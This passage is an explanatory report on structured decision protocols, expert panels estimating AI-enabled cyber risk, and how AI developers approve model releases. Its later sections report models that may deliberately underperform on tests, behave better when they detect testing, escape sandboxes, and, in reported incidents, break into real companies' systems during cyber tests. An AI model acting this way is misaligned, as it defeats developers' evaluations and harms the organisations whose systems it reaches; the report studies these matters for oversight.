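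Both kinds of tool also make many mistakes. Of every 100 people whom the tools for violent offending classed as high risk, about 59 didn't go on to commit a violent offence, while about 9 of every 100 classed as low risk did. A hospital could reasonably use a high-risk rating to decide whom to assess more closely, but the rating would be a weak reason to detain someone.

### No direct test of the protocol

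Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of the Mediating Assessments Protocol itself. The 2019 article reports that people at the venture capital firm found the protocol saved time and thought it had led to better decisions on several investments, but that "quantitative effects will take years to assess". *Noise*, published two years later, relies on its authors' experience with companies and government agencies that had adopted some or all of the steps.

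According to Kahneman, analysts in a Canadian programme that evaluates inventions rate each one on 37 criteria, such as need and production cost, and summarise the ratings in a letter grade. Of 411 inventions with the lowest grade, five reached the market and none succeeded. But most inventions fail anyway, and about half the inventors gave up after receiving a grade that clearly predicted failure, so the grades may have caused some of the failures. A fairer test of the grades would also need the success rate of inventions with good grades.

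An investment firm could test the protocol by randomly assigning half of its proposals to it and following all the companies for several years, including those the firm rejected. A quicker test would be to have two committees judge the same proposals independently, with and without the protocol, and see whether they agree more often when they use it. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that evaluations by supposedly interchangeable professionals often differ by 50% or more, so agreement could improve a lot. Greater agreement would show that the protocol makes decisions more consistent, but not that it makes them better.

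### Should a formula make the final decision?

Kahneman and his co-authors leave the last step to the board's judgment, although they accept that formulas generally combine information better than people do. This choice is the hardest part of the protocol to defend. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled studies of how employers and universities combine information about applicants. People who combined the information in their heads predicted job performance, promotion and grades consistently less well than formulas did, even when they were experts who knew the job and the organisation. For job performance, the formulas' predictions were more than 50% better, according to the abstract on Decision Science News.

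Inconsistency can explain a gap of this size. Suppose a formula's scores correlate at 0.45 with job performance. A manager sees the same information and uses roughly the same weights, but varies them from one candidate to the next, so the manager's ratings correlate at 0.65 with the formula's scores. If the differences are random, the manager's ratings correlate at 0.65 × 0.45 = 0.29 with performance. The formula's correlation with performance is then 54% higher, even though the manager has no bias. *In hiring, algorithms beat instinct* (Kuncel, Klieger and Ones, 2014) also found that irrelevant information distracted the people making the decisions.

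A board may be able to use a formula even if it has no past mergers from which to calculate weights. Kahneman describes work by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found that putting several relevant measures on the same scale and adding them up predicts new cases about as well as a formula with fitted weights. The anaesthetist Virginia Apgar's 1953 test for newborn babies works in a similar way. Staff score heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour from 0 to 2 each and add up the results. A total of 8 or more means the baby is in good condition, while 4 or less means the baby needs immediate help.

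Dawes's result concerns predictions that can turn out right or wrong. Whether a board should care more about profit or about keeping jobs is partly a question of values, which research on hiring can't answer. The board can still choose its weights before it sees any scores. Ricky Morton, who advises British public bodies on large contracts, commented under the 2019 article that European procurement rules had required him to do this. Executives and politicians objected that a formula devalued their expertise. Morton thought the method worked because many of the partnerships had lasted, but that doesn't show they were the best choices.

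*Noise* gives other reasons for a final judgment. One is that people who know the formula will adjust their scores to get the decision they want. With five equally weighted dimensions, someone who raises two scores by 2 points each lifts the average by 0.8. This is a danger when the same people score and decide, but a much smaller one when the dimensions are scored by separate assessors with no stake in the result. Leaving the decision to judgment doesn't remove the problem, because a board that wants the deal can ignore the low scores.

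A better reason is that a decisive fact may turn up that no dimension covers. Psychologists call this a broken-leg case, after Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man's visits to the cinema but doesn't account for the leg he has just broken. A board has to be able to act on such a fact. But people also treat facts as decisive when they aren't, so Kahneman warns employers not to invent broken legs to justify hiring a favourite. A chair can limit this by accepting only a specific, checkable fact that hasn't already affected a score. "The competitor's main patent expires in March" might qualify, but "I don't trust their chief executive" would not.

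Veto conditions are often given as a reason to keep the final decision holistic, but a formula can include them. The water company could decide in advance to buy the sensors if they average at least 5 and score at least 4 on every dimension. With the scores that Ruth and Sam reached by dividing the dimensions, the choice of final step changes the decision:

| Final step | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
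| Average of the five scores | 5.5 | Buy |
| Average, with a minimum of 4 on each dimension | 5.5, but false alarms score 3 | Don't buy |
| Average and the board's overall score of 4, with equal weight | 4.75 | Don't buy |
| Free discussion and a vote | Depends on the board | Unknown |

The minimum makes sense if too many false alarms lead staff to ignore the system, because good leak detection would then be of little use. The company should set the minimum before seeing the scores. Otherwise, someone who dislikes the system could choose a minimum that it fails.

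The third option in the table treats the overall judgment as one more score, as the army did. *Making decisions from an interview* (2000) supports this approach. In a large database of structured interviews, a formula did better than the interviewers' overall judgments, but the two together were the most accurate. An overall judgment can improve accuracy if it reflects information that the separate scores miss. Suppose the formula has a correlation of 0.40 with the outcome and the overall judgment has a correlation of 0.35. If the correlation between them is 0.5, their average has a correlation of (0.40 + 0.35)/√(2 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.43 with the outcome, better than either alone. If the correlation between them is 0.9, their average has a correlation of only 0.38 with the outcome, worse than the formula alone.

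Kahneman advises a manager who is hiring alone to skip the overall score, add up the six trait scores and take the candidate with the highest total. This need not contradict what he learned in the army, because the interviewers there didn't make the final decision. A manager who makes that decision could let a strong impression override everything else.

On this evidence, a committee would do best to use a formula with minimum scores, include its overall judgment at a fixed weight, and depart from the result only for a decisive fact that the dimensions don't cover. That goes further than the protocol's inventors recommend. They expect executives to reject a procedure that limits their discretion, and they may be right. But In-Mind's *Risk assessment tools and criminal reoffending* warns that an evaluator can complete a structured tool and still reach a biased conclusion. If a board insists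 on a free vote, it can at least calculate the formula's answer first and write down why it disagrees. After enough decisions, those records would show whether the board's exceptions turned out better than the formula.

### Overlapping and missing dimensions

Both a formula and a final judgment depend on the list of dimensions, and overlapping dimensions give some facts too much weight. Suppose the water company has learned nothing new about the sensors but splits false alarms into three dimensions, for alarms caused by rain, animals and electrical faults. If each scores 3, the average of the seven scores falls from 5.5 to 4.8 and the company no longer buys the sensors. If it instead splits leak detection into three dimensions that each score 9, the average rises to 6.5.

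A free discussion has the same problem, since three low scores on a slide look worse than one. The simplest solution is to average related scores first, so that together they count as one dimension. The person who proposes a purchase shouldn't write the list of dimensions alone, because they could split the purchase's strengths into many dimensions and its weaknesses into few.

Scores can be correlated even when they measure different things. A company with good managers will often have good products too, so high scores on both don't prove a halo effect. Agreement between the scores is more informative when they come from separate assessors. If one person rates the managers from interviews and references, and another rates the products from customers' records, neither has copied the other's impression.

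A missing dimension is more dangerous than an overlap because it doesn't show up in the scores. The water company's five dimensions describe the sensors but leave out whether anyone can act on an alarm. The panel on Britain's old dams thought some could fail in less than a day. If it takes a week to lower the water in a reservoir, a perfect system might give people downstream time to leave, but it wouldn't save the dam. Similarly, none of the XMRV panel's questions covered whether the virus infected people.

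Before the assessors begin, the committee can look for risks missing from the list of dimensions by supposing that every dimension scores 10 and asking how the decision could still turn out badly. Someone outside the project should answer too, since the people who wrote the list will tend to think of the risks already on it. If a new risk emerges during the meeting, the board can adjourn and have someone assess it separately. Otherwise the board will judge only that risk on a first impression, even though it may matter most.

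## Expert panels on AI risk

Tests of AI models mostly measure what a model can do, such as whether it can solve a hacking puzzle. They don't show how much more damage criminals would do with the model's help. Data on such damage are scarce, so researchers have asked panels of experts to estimate it.

### From hacking puzzles to cyberattacks

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk, held a two-hour online workshop for *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. In their scenario, a criminal group sends targeted emails to a large US company, installs malware on its systems, and steals data or demands a ransom. The experts estimated the chance that the group succeeds with the malware, given that the emails have worked. The organisers told them that the chance without a language model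 was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters in another study.

The organisers described the model's capability using five puzzles from Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. For each puzzle, the experts had to assume it was the hardest one the model could reliably solve. They followed a short version of the IDEA protocol, with seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss and two and a half to revise. They worked in two groups that didn't hear each other's discussions. The table shows the averages of their final answers.

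| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | Time taken by the fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve the harder puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware involves many connected problems, unlike a self-contained puzzle, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

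For the hardest puzzle, the published answers were 70%, 70% and 75% in one group and 38% and 38% in the other. The paper's summary gives a range of 40% to 65% for a model that can solve nearly all of Cybench, and none of the five answers falls inside it. The experts held two fairly firm and incompatible views, but a reader who saw only the summary would think they were unsure.

Splitting the panel made the disagreement between the two sides easy to see. Discussion brought the answers within each group closer together, as it usually does. On the first puzzle, group A's answers ranged from 27% to 35% before the discussion and from 28% to 29% after it. If everyone had discussed the puzzles together, the two sides' answers might also have converged, which would have hidden the disagreement.

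The estimates are weak evidence. The organisers invited 20 people, but only seven gave estimates for every puzzle. The organisers excluded answers from two of the seven, who had misread the question, which left five answers for each of the three hardest puzzles, two of them from group B. Participants asked how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model solved the puzzle every time or just once. Some also felt pushed to raise their estimate with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

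### Chaining the estimates together

The workshop covered one step of an attack. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe how to estimate the damage from a whole type of attack. They multiply the number of criminal groups, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt gets through every step, and the damage from a successful attempt. Experts estimate these figures first for attackers without AI and then for attackers using models of increasing ability.

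Small increases in several factors can multiply into a large increase in expected damage. Suppose 50 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If a language model raises the number of groups and the damage per successful attack by a fifth each, and the attempts per group and the success rate by half each, expected damage is 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.24 times as high, or about $65 million a year.

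Disagreements also multiply from step to step. If two experts differed on each of three consecutive steps by as much as groups A and B did on the hardest puzzle, their final figures would differ by a factor of almost 7.

The method deals with this by keeping each expert's answers together. A computer simulates the attack many times, each time picking one expert at random and using only that person's figures. Suppose an optimist gives two steps a 20% chance each and a pessimist gives them 80% each. The optimist's chance for both steps is 4% and the pessimist's is 64%, so the average is 34%. Averaging the experts at each step first would give 50% × 50% = 25%, which is too low if one of them is right throughout. The method weights the experts equally, because each is equally likely to be picked.

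The experts give ranges as well as best guesses, and a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the field in question. To check that reviewers were paying attention, the researchers sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that the reviewer was paying attention, but it doesn't test anyone's own estimates.

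Murray, Barrett and colleagues also point out that the method probably underestimates rare, very large losses and doesn't account for easier attacks attracting more criminals. Testers may also fail to bring out a model's full abilities, or the model may deliberately do badly on the tests. Either would make every estimate in every chain too low, however carefully the experts had worked.

Some of the method's predictions are testable. One risk model predicts a large rise in ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI systems can solve nearly all of BountyBench, another set of security tasks. Security companies should be able to detect a rise of that size, although it would be hard to prove that AI caused it.

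### A Delphi study of 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a much larger and broader panel for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to cyberattacks, but experts estimated the severity only of those they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

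For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on a similar scale. The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies carried on as before, and once assuming that they took practical, affordable precautions. These are some of the average probabilities of catastrophic harm:

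| Risk | Carrying on as before | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks averaged at least 10%, and all 24 still averaged at least 5% with them.

These figures are easy to misread. The 21% chance of catastrophic harm from cyberattacks and weapons includes outcomes with at least $100 billion in losses but fewer than a million deaths. The organisers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because some kinds of damage already exceeded that amount. As a result, a $50 billion loss fits no level. For risks such as concentration of power, the top level includes "authoritarian lock-in", which experts may interpret very differently.

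The probabilities also can't be added up, because the same disaster could count under dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and competition. Nobody asked the experts how likely it was that at least one catastrophe would happen.

Averages can also hide a split among experts. If eight experts say 5% and two say 80%, the average is 20%, four times the estimate most of them gave. The published 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far it might be from the truth. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

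The sample probably overrepresents experts who are worried about AI. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues, and each risk was rated by people who work on it. Environmental harm had the fewest specialists, 34, yet it was one of the five risks that stayed above 10% with precautions. Saeri and colleagues say the results are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. This is a loose check, since an estimate of 20% would pass even if the platforms' forecast were 2%.

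Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the panel's answers, the written comments, and summaries of those comments, some produced by AI. The survey filled in each expert's earlier answers automatically. This saved time but made keeping an answer easier than changing it, so stable answers don't necessarily show that the experts had reconsidered and still agreed. The paper concentrates on the final ratings, but the data are public, so other researchers can work out how much each expert's answers changed and whether those who dropped out had different views.

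The panel also rated who should deal with each risk, and gave most of the responsibility to governments, regulators and developers of general-purpose AI. These ratings are value judgments rather than estimates. Saeri and colleagues note that better data could settle who is exposed to a risk, but that disagreements about responsibility are largely about values.

### Confidence in safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough. It divides a main claim, such as "this model can't help criminals carry out serious cyberattacks", into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A decision-maker then needs to know how much confidence to place in the main claim.

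High confidence in a claim is hard to reach when it depends on many smaller claims. If the main claim depends on ten independent smaller claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. For 95% confidence in the main claim, each smaller claim would need about a 99.5% chance of being true. If the smaller claims all rely on the same test, they may all be true or all be false together, and this calculation no longer applies.

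Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, proposed a Delphi exercise to estimate confidence in the smaller claims. For the panel, they asked a language model to answer as 50 different experts, such as a macroeconomist. This makes the exercise quick and easy to repeat, but its value depends on how well language models do this work.

### Language models as panellists

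SaferAI also created simulated experts to avoid the month of work that each of its risk models requires. It used five detailed profiles of cybersecurity specialists, including one who leads simulated attacks on companies, and averaged their answers. The estimates rose with the difficulty of the puzzles and changed sensibly when the attackers became more skilled or the defences stronger. The estimated effects of the same AI models differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points between two sets of security tasks. These tests show that the simulated experts were consistent, but not that their estimates were accurate.

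In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) added a test against known answers. They asked panels of five simulated experts to predict how many security tasks each AI agent would solve, given the other agents' results. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models of 2025, the predictions were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average. Predicting the average of the other agents' results gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Most of this skill disappeared when the researchers hid the names of the agents and the tests, so the predictions relied on the models' prior knowledge of each agent.

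The simulated experts were worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. Lorenz and Fritz hadn't asked for 90% ranges, so this doesn't prove overconfidence, but the ranges can't be treated as 90% ranges.

They also repeated the malware workshop with language models. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from group A's by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than either group. Replacing the human panel with a language model would not have settled the dispute, because the organisers would have picked a side when they picked the model, perhaps without noticing.

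One clear advantage of simulated panels is that organisers can rerun them. In a repeat of a SaferAI study on ransomware, both models gave surprisingly low estimates of ransom payments. The simulated experts were told that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that the payment is $550,000. The question was about the size of the payment, but most of them had started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. The researchers found this in the written reasons, reworded the question and got estimates much closer to the human panel's. Organisers could also use a simulated panel to find ambiguous wording before asking real experts.

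### Do the models make the same mistakes?

Averaging helps only if the panellists' errors differ, and simulated experts that run on the same model hardly differ. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found an average gap of 2.4 percentage points between different profiles running on one model, and 4.8 points between different models playing the same profile. After the experts had seen a summary of each other's answers, the gap between profiles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models shrank only to 4.4. Five profiles on one model are therefore closer to one expert answering five times than to a panel. If the correlation between their errors were 0.9, they would be equivalent to 1.1 independent experts.

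Using models from different companies is better, but those models learn from much of the same text. On the ransom question, four of the five simulated experts made the same mistake on each of the two models, which suggests that the models can go wrong together. When the researchers repeated the 2018 ice-sheet panel, both models predicted that melting ice sheets would raise sea level by about 65 mm by 2050 under strong warming, while the human experts' median was 120 mm. The models may be right, but their agreement is weak evidence of that if both learned from the same papers.

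A proper test would give several models the same seed questions and compare their errors as well as their average scores. If their estimates tend to be too high or too low on the same questions, adding more models won't help much, and weighting them by performance can't remove the shared error.

### How earlier forecasts about AI turned out

Human experts, too, can err in the same direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, about the progress of AI. The specialists gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Their Brier scores on this question were 0.84 and 0.95, worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have received.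 Both groups also underestimated progress on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

The institute later asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity about epidemics caused by people, by accident or on purpose. Their median estimate was a 0.3% chance per year of one that killed more than 100,000 people. They thought the chance would rise to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most didn't expect this before 2030, but tests showed that a model had already reached that level in April 2025.

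This shows the value of asking separately when a capability will arrive and what will follow if it does, although it doesn't show whether the 1.5% was right. The specialists were wrong about the date, but a reader could still move from their first estimate to their second, which is five times as high. SaferAI's panels have the same advantage, because they ask what criminals could do with a model of a given ability. The Delphi study's five-year probabilities combine both judgments, so nobody can update them this way when AI advances faster than the panel expected.

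The record also doesn't show whose estimates of catastrophe to trust. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities. The specialists were closer than the superforecasters on the mathematics question, but predicting what AI can do is a different skill from predicting how much harm it will cause.

### Separating ignorance from probability

An expert who gives a probability of 50% may be relying on strong evidence, such as thousands of tosses of a coin, or may have no idea. Some researchers would therefore let experts state their ignorance separately. In **Dempster–Shafer theory**, an expert might put 30% on "the attack succeeds" and 20% on "the attack fails", and leave 50% uncommitted because the evidence doesn't favour either. The chance of success then lies between 30% and 80%. Someone deciding whether to release a model would see how much the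 expert had left uncommitted for lack of evidence, and might order more tests.

People who prefer ordinary probabilities reply that a decision needs a single figure. Suppose a safeguard costs $40 million and would prevent an attack that costs $100 million. If the attack has a 30% chance of success, the expected loss is $30 million and the safeguard isn't worth buying, but at 80% the expected loss is $80 million and it is. A range from 30% to 80% therefore doesn't settle the decision, and any rule for choosing a point within it brings back a single probability. An expert who leaves all the probability uncommitted can also never be wrong, which makes it hard to measure the expert's accuracy.

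Probabilists can also express ignorance by saying how much new evidence would change their estimate. One more toss should hardly change the estimate for a well-tested coin, but a single good experiment might move an estimate about malware from 50% to 20% or 80%. Murray, Barrett and colleagues accept that methods like Dempster–Shafer represent ignorance clearly, but chose ordinary probabilities, partly because the alternatives can require much more computation.

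The probabilists have the better argument about the final calculation, but a decision-maker also needs to know the main evidence behind the probability and the test most likely to change it. A panel can report both alongside the probability.

### Panels without seed questions

None of the human panels on AI risk described here reports scoring its members on seed questions. Murray, Barrett and colleagues give their experts practice in stating probabilities and then treat them all equally. Readers therefore can't tell from these panels whether an expert's ranges are too narrow or whether the whole panel is overconfident.

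AI is a good subject for seed questions because new results appear often. Organisers could ask experts what share of the tasks in a new test the next model will solve, or how many incidents of a certain type a security company will report next quarter. The organisers would have the answers within months. An expert who does well on such questions may still misjudge what criminals will do, so some questions should cover how people use AI as well as AI itself.

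Murray, Barrett and colleagues hope to publish predictions before the results of uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. Such a study could also test both sides of the malware dispute. Suppose 50 people with the skills of a typical criminal group try to get malware past the defences of an isolated test network, using a model that can solve the hardest of the five puzzles. About 36 should succeed if group A's estimate is right, and about 19 if group B's is. Chance would usually shift either figure by only three or four, so one study of this size could show which group was closer.

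## How AI developers approve deployments now

The companies that build the most capable AI models decide for themselves whether to release them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that lists the dangers they test for, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and describes how they approve a model. These procedures resemble the protocols that score each dimension separately, because staff assess each danger before someone makes an overall judgment.

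### Who writes, advises and decides

Anthropic publishes its main safety document, the Risk Report, every three to six months. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, internal experts draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and outside experts usually comment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. Afterwards, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors, receive the report, the decision and the internal criticism. They have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models would pose anyway.

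Anthropic doesn't have to publish a new Risk Report for every new model. But if a model is much more capable than those it has already analysed publicly, it publishes a separate analysis. This can be part of the system card, a document about the model's tests and safeguards.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise the risk before it releases a model with "High" capabilities. For a model with "Critical" capabilities, it must also have such safeguards during development.

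When a model reaches a critical capability level, Google DeepMind's staff write a safety case for it, and general release follows only if a governance body approves the case (Google DeepMind, 2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the company later extended these reviews to large internal rollouts. According to Google (2026), the Launch Review forum approves model releases.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
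|---|---|---|---|
| Has the model reached a dangerous capability? | Judgment based on tests and other evidence; one threshold includes a number | Judgment based on tests and a written definition | Judgment based on tests and written capability levels |
| Are the safeguards good enough? | Written argument | Judgment, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Written argument |
| Can the company go ahead? | Overall judgment by two executives | Overall judgment by the leadership | Approval by a review forum |
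| What does the company publish? | Redacted Risk Reports and system cards | System cards | Safety reports and model cards |

Anthropic keeps some record of dissent, since internal criticism goes to its executives and board. But its procedure doesn't require experts to state a probability or a range, so nobody can score their judgments later. OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish their verdicts, but outsiders can't see how much the people who reached them disagreed.

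Publication also depends on the company keeping its commitments. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, apparently breaking its promises to governments. Google DeepMind has since updated its framework twice, but the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* still finds the governance section thin and outside accountability limited.

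### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

In August 2026 OpenAI concluded it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra and confirmed the rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and planned to offer the most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers first.

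OpenAI's "Critical" rating describes what a model can do, so tests can provide evidence against it. If Astra kept failing to break into well-protected test networks, the rating would look too high. But the decision to release the model also depended on whether the safeguards would stop criminals from using these abilities, and tests of the abilities alone provide no evidence about that.

OpenAI updated the system card on 22 September, after the release, to add results from revised alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (OpenAI, 2026). Anyone judging the original decision has to separate the evidence OpenAI had on 3 September from what it added later.

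### Anthropic's "low" rating

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, along with Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stronger safeguards against misuse. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions) as low.

Some of the evidence came from controlled tests, in which Anthropic found fewer escapes from sandboxes (environments meant to keep a model away from other systems), according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026). But models may behave better when they think someone is testing them, and Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. These results are therefore weaker evidence of how the model will behave in real use.

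No formula turns such results into a rating. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews most major system cards, describes the process this way: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he adds that this usually leads to good decisions, and he tentatively agrees with the low rating.

Anthropic's assessment of biological risk also combined measurements with judgment. In one exercise, teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 to write research plans, and graders estimated that reproducing them without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no plan had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided the model had not reached its threshold for helping to develop new biological weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what score would have changed the decision. Anthropic did not state a cut-off, so readers can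 see that the model has improved but not how close it is to the threshold.

### What "low" commits the assessor to

The main text of Anthropic's policy doesn't attach a probability to "low". It also uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", with examples such as threats to human existence. Readers may therefore imagine very different risks. One reader might take "very low" to mean a 0.1% chance of catastrophe a year and "low" to mean 1%, which makes a change from "very low" to "low" a tenfold increase, while another might think the risk has doubled.

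Even Anthropic has mixed up the two ratings. The summary of the Mythos 5 system card gave the alignment risk as "low" until 25 June, when Anthropic (2026) corrected it to "very low" to match the detailed assessment, though the model had not changed. The mistake would have been easier to notice if both the summary and the assessment had given a probability.

In August Anthropic raised the rating to "low". In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes this to "increased uncertainty" after four incidents in which models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One incident dated from January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, so it had rated the risk "very low" in June without knowing about evidence in its own records.

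These events gave Anthropic a reason to change its earlier rating, though they didn't prove that rating wrong, since nobody had claimed that misbehaviour was impossible. But the word "low" combines how likely a catastrophe is with how sure the assessors are, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic now thinks a catastrophe is more likely or is just less confident in its old estimate.

A year without a catastrophe would hardly test the rating either, because such a year is likely whether the risk is 0.1% or 1%. Counting more common events, such as sandbox escapes in real use, could test it better if Anthropic said beforehand how many it expected.

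The policy's main text also doesn't link a rating to a decision. Its thresholds determine which safeguards a model needs, but no rule requires Anthropic to delay a release if the risk rises from "very low" to "low". Officials on Montserrat had a similar problem when the committee gave them a risk estimate of 1 in 1,000 and nobody had decided what level of risk was tolerable.

Vague words are also hard to combine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its claim that hidden, severe misalignment is "very unlikely" on four smaller claims. Two conclude that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Suppose "unlikely" means 20% (odds of 0.25) and "somewhat unlikely" means 35% (odds of 0.54), and that each claim comes from independent evidence and starts from even odds. Multiplying the odds gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 = 0.018, or a probability of about 2%,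 which many people would call very unlikely. But if all four claims depend on the same tests, the combined probability might be no lower than 20%.

### What outside reviewers found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 could automate dangerous research as very low. Most of its usual tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

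The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that this answer could mean anything from 0% to 50%. The survey results would have been the same if all 16 employees had thought the chance was 1% or if all 16 had thought it was 45%, so they couldn't support a rating of "very low".

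Five employees first gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted them individually and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had changed their minds. A Delphi panel also asks people with unusual answers to explain them, but Anthropic followed up only on the higher-risk answers. One of the five never gave a direct answer, yet Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed people to change their answers, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

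METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests rather than on Anthropic's evidence. It also relied on the fact that people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated such research. Anthropic was expected to correct the description of the survey, but the rating stayed the same.

METR worked on this review from 6 March to 27 April, when the model was already on the market. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but didn't use it. Its current policy asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving a report, which they receive only after the executives have approved it. Anthropic says it may later require this review to come before the board's. By contrast, reviewers of a SSHAC earthquake study follow the work from the beginning.

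Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026) summarizes the findings of a second, deeper review, in which METR's staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It reports that they spent over eleven weeks on the review, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met if AI progress is twice as fast as before and AI has plausibly caused much of the increase.

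METR estimated that the models' scores were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If we treat the interval as a probability distribution that follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale above the best estimate, the chance that the true figure exceeds the threshold of 2 is about 40%. Whether Anthropic should treat the threshold as crossed then depends on how sure it has to be.

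In a public document in August, Anthropic said its acceleration had "not yet" reached a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version called a higher figure "plausible". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic nevertheless decided in November that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, a decision Mowshowitz disputes.

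OpenAI and Anthropic responded differently to similar doubts. OpenAI tightened its safeguards when it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical. Anthropic thought it plausible that its threshold had been crossed, but did not declare it crossed. Readers need to know which standard a company uses, because the same evidence can lead to opposite verdicts.

Anthropic's verdict on this threshold also affects whether it must accept an outside review. Its policy requires one only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold and the public report leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for one. METR's reviews went beyond that minimum, but the public can't check much of the second one because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),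 Anthropic did this to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers.

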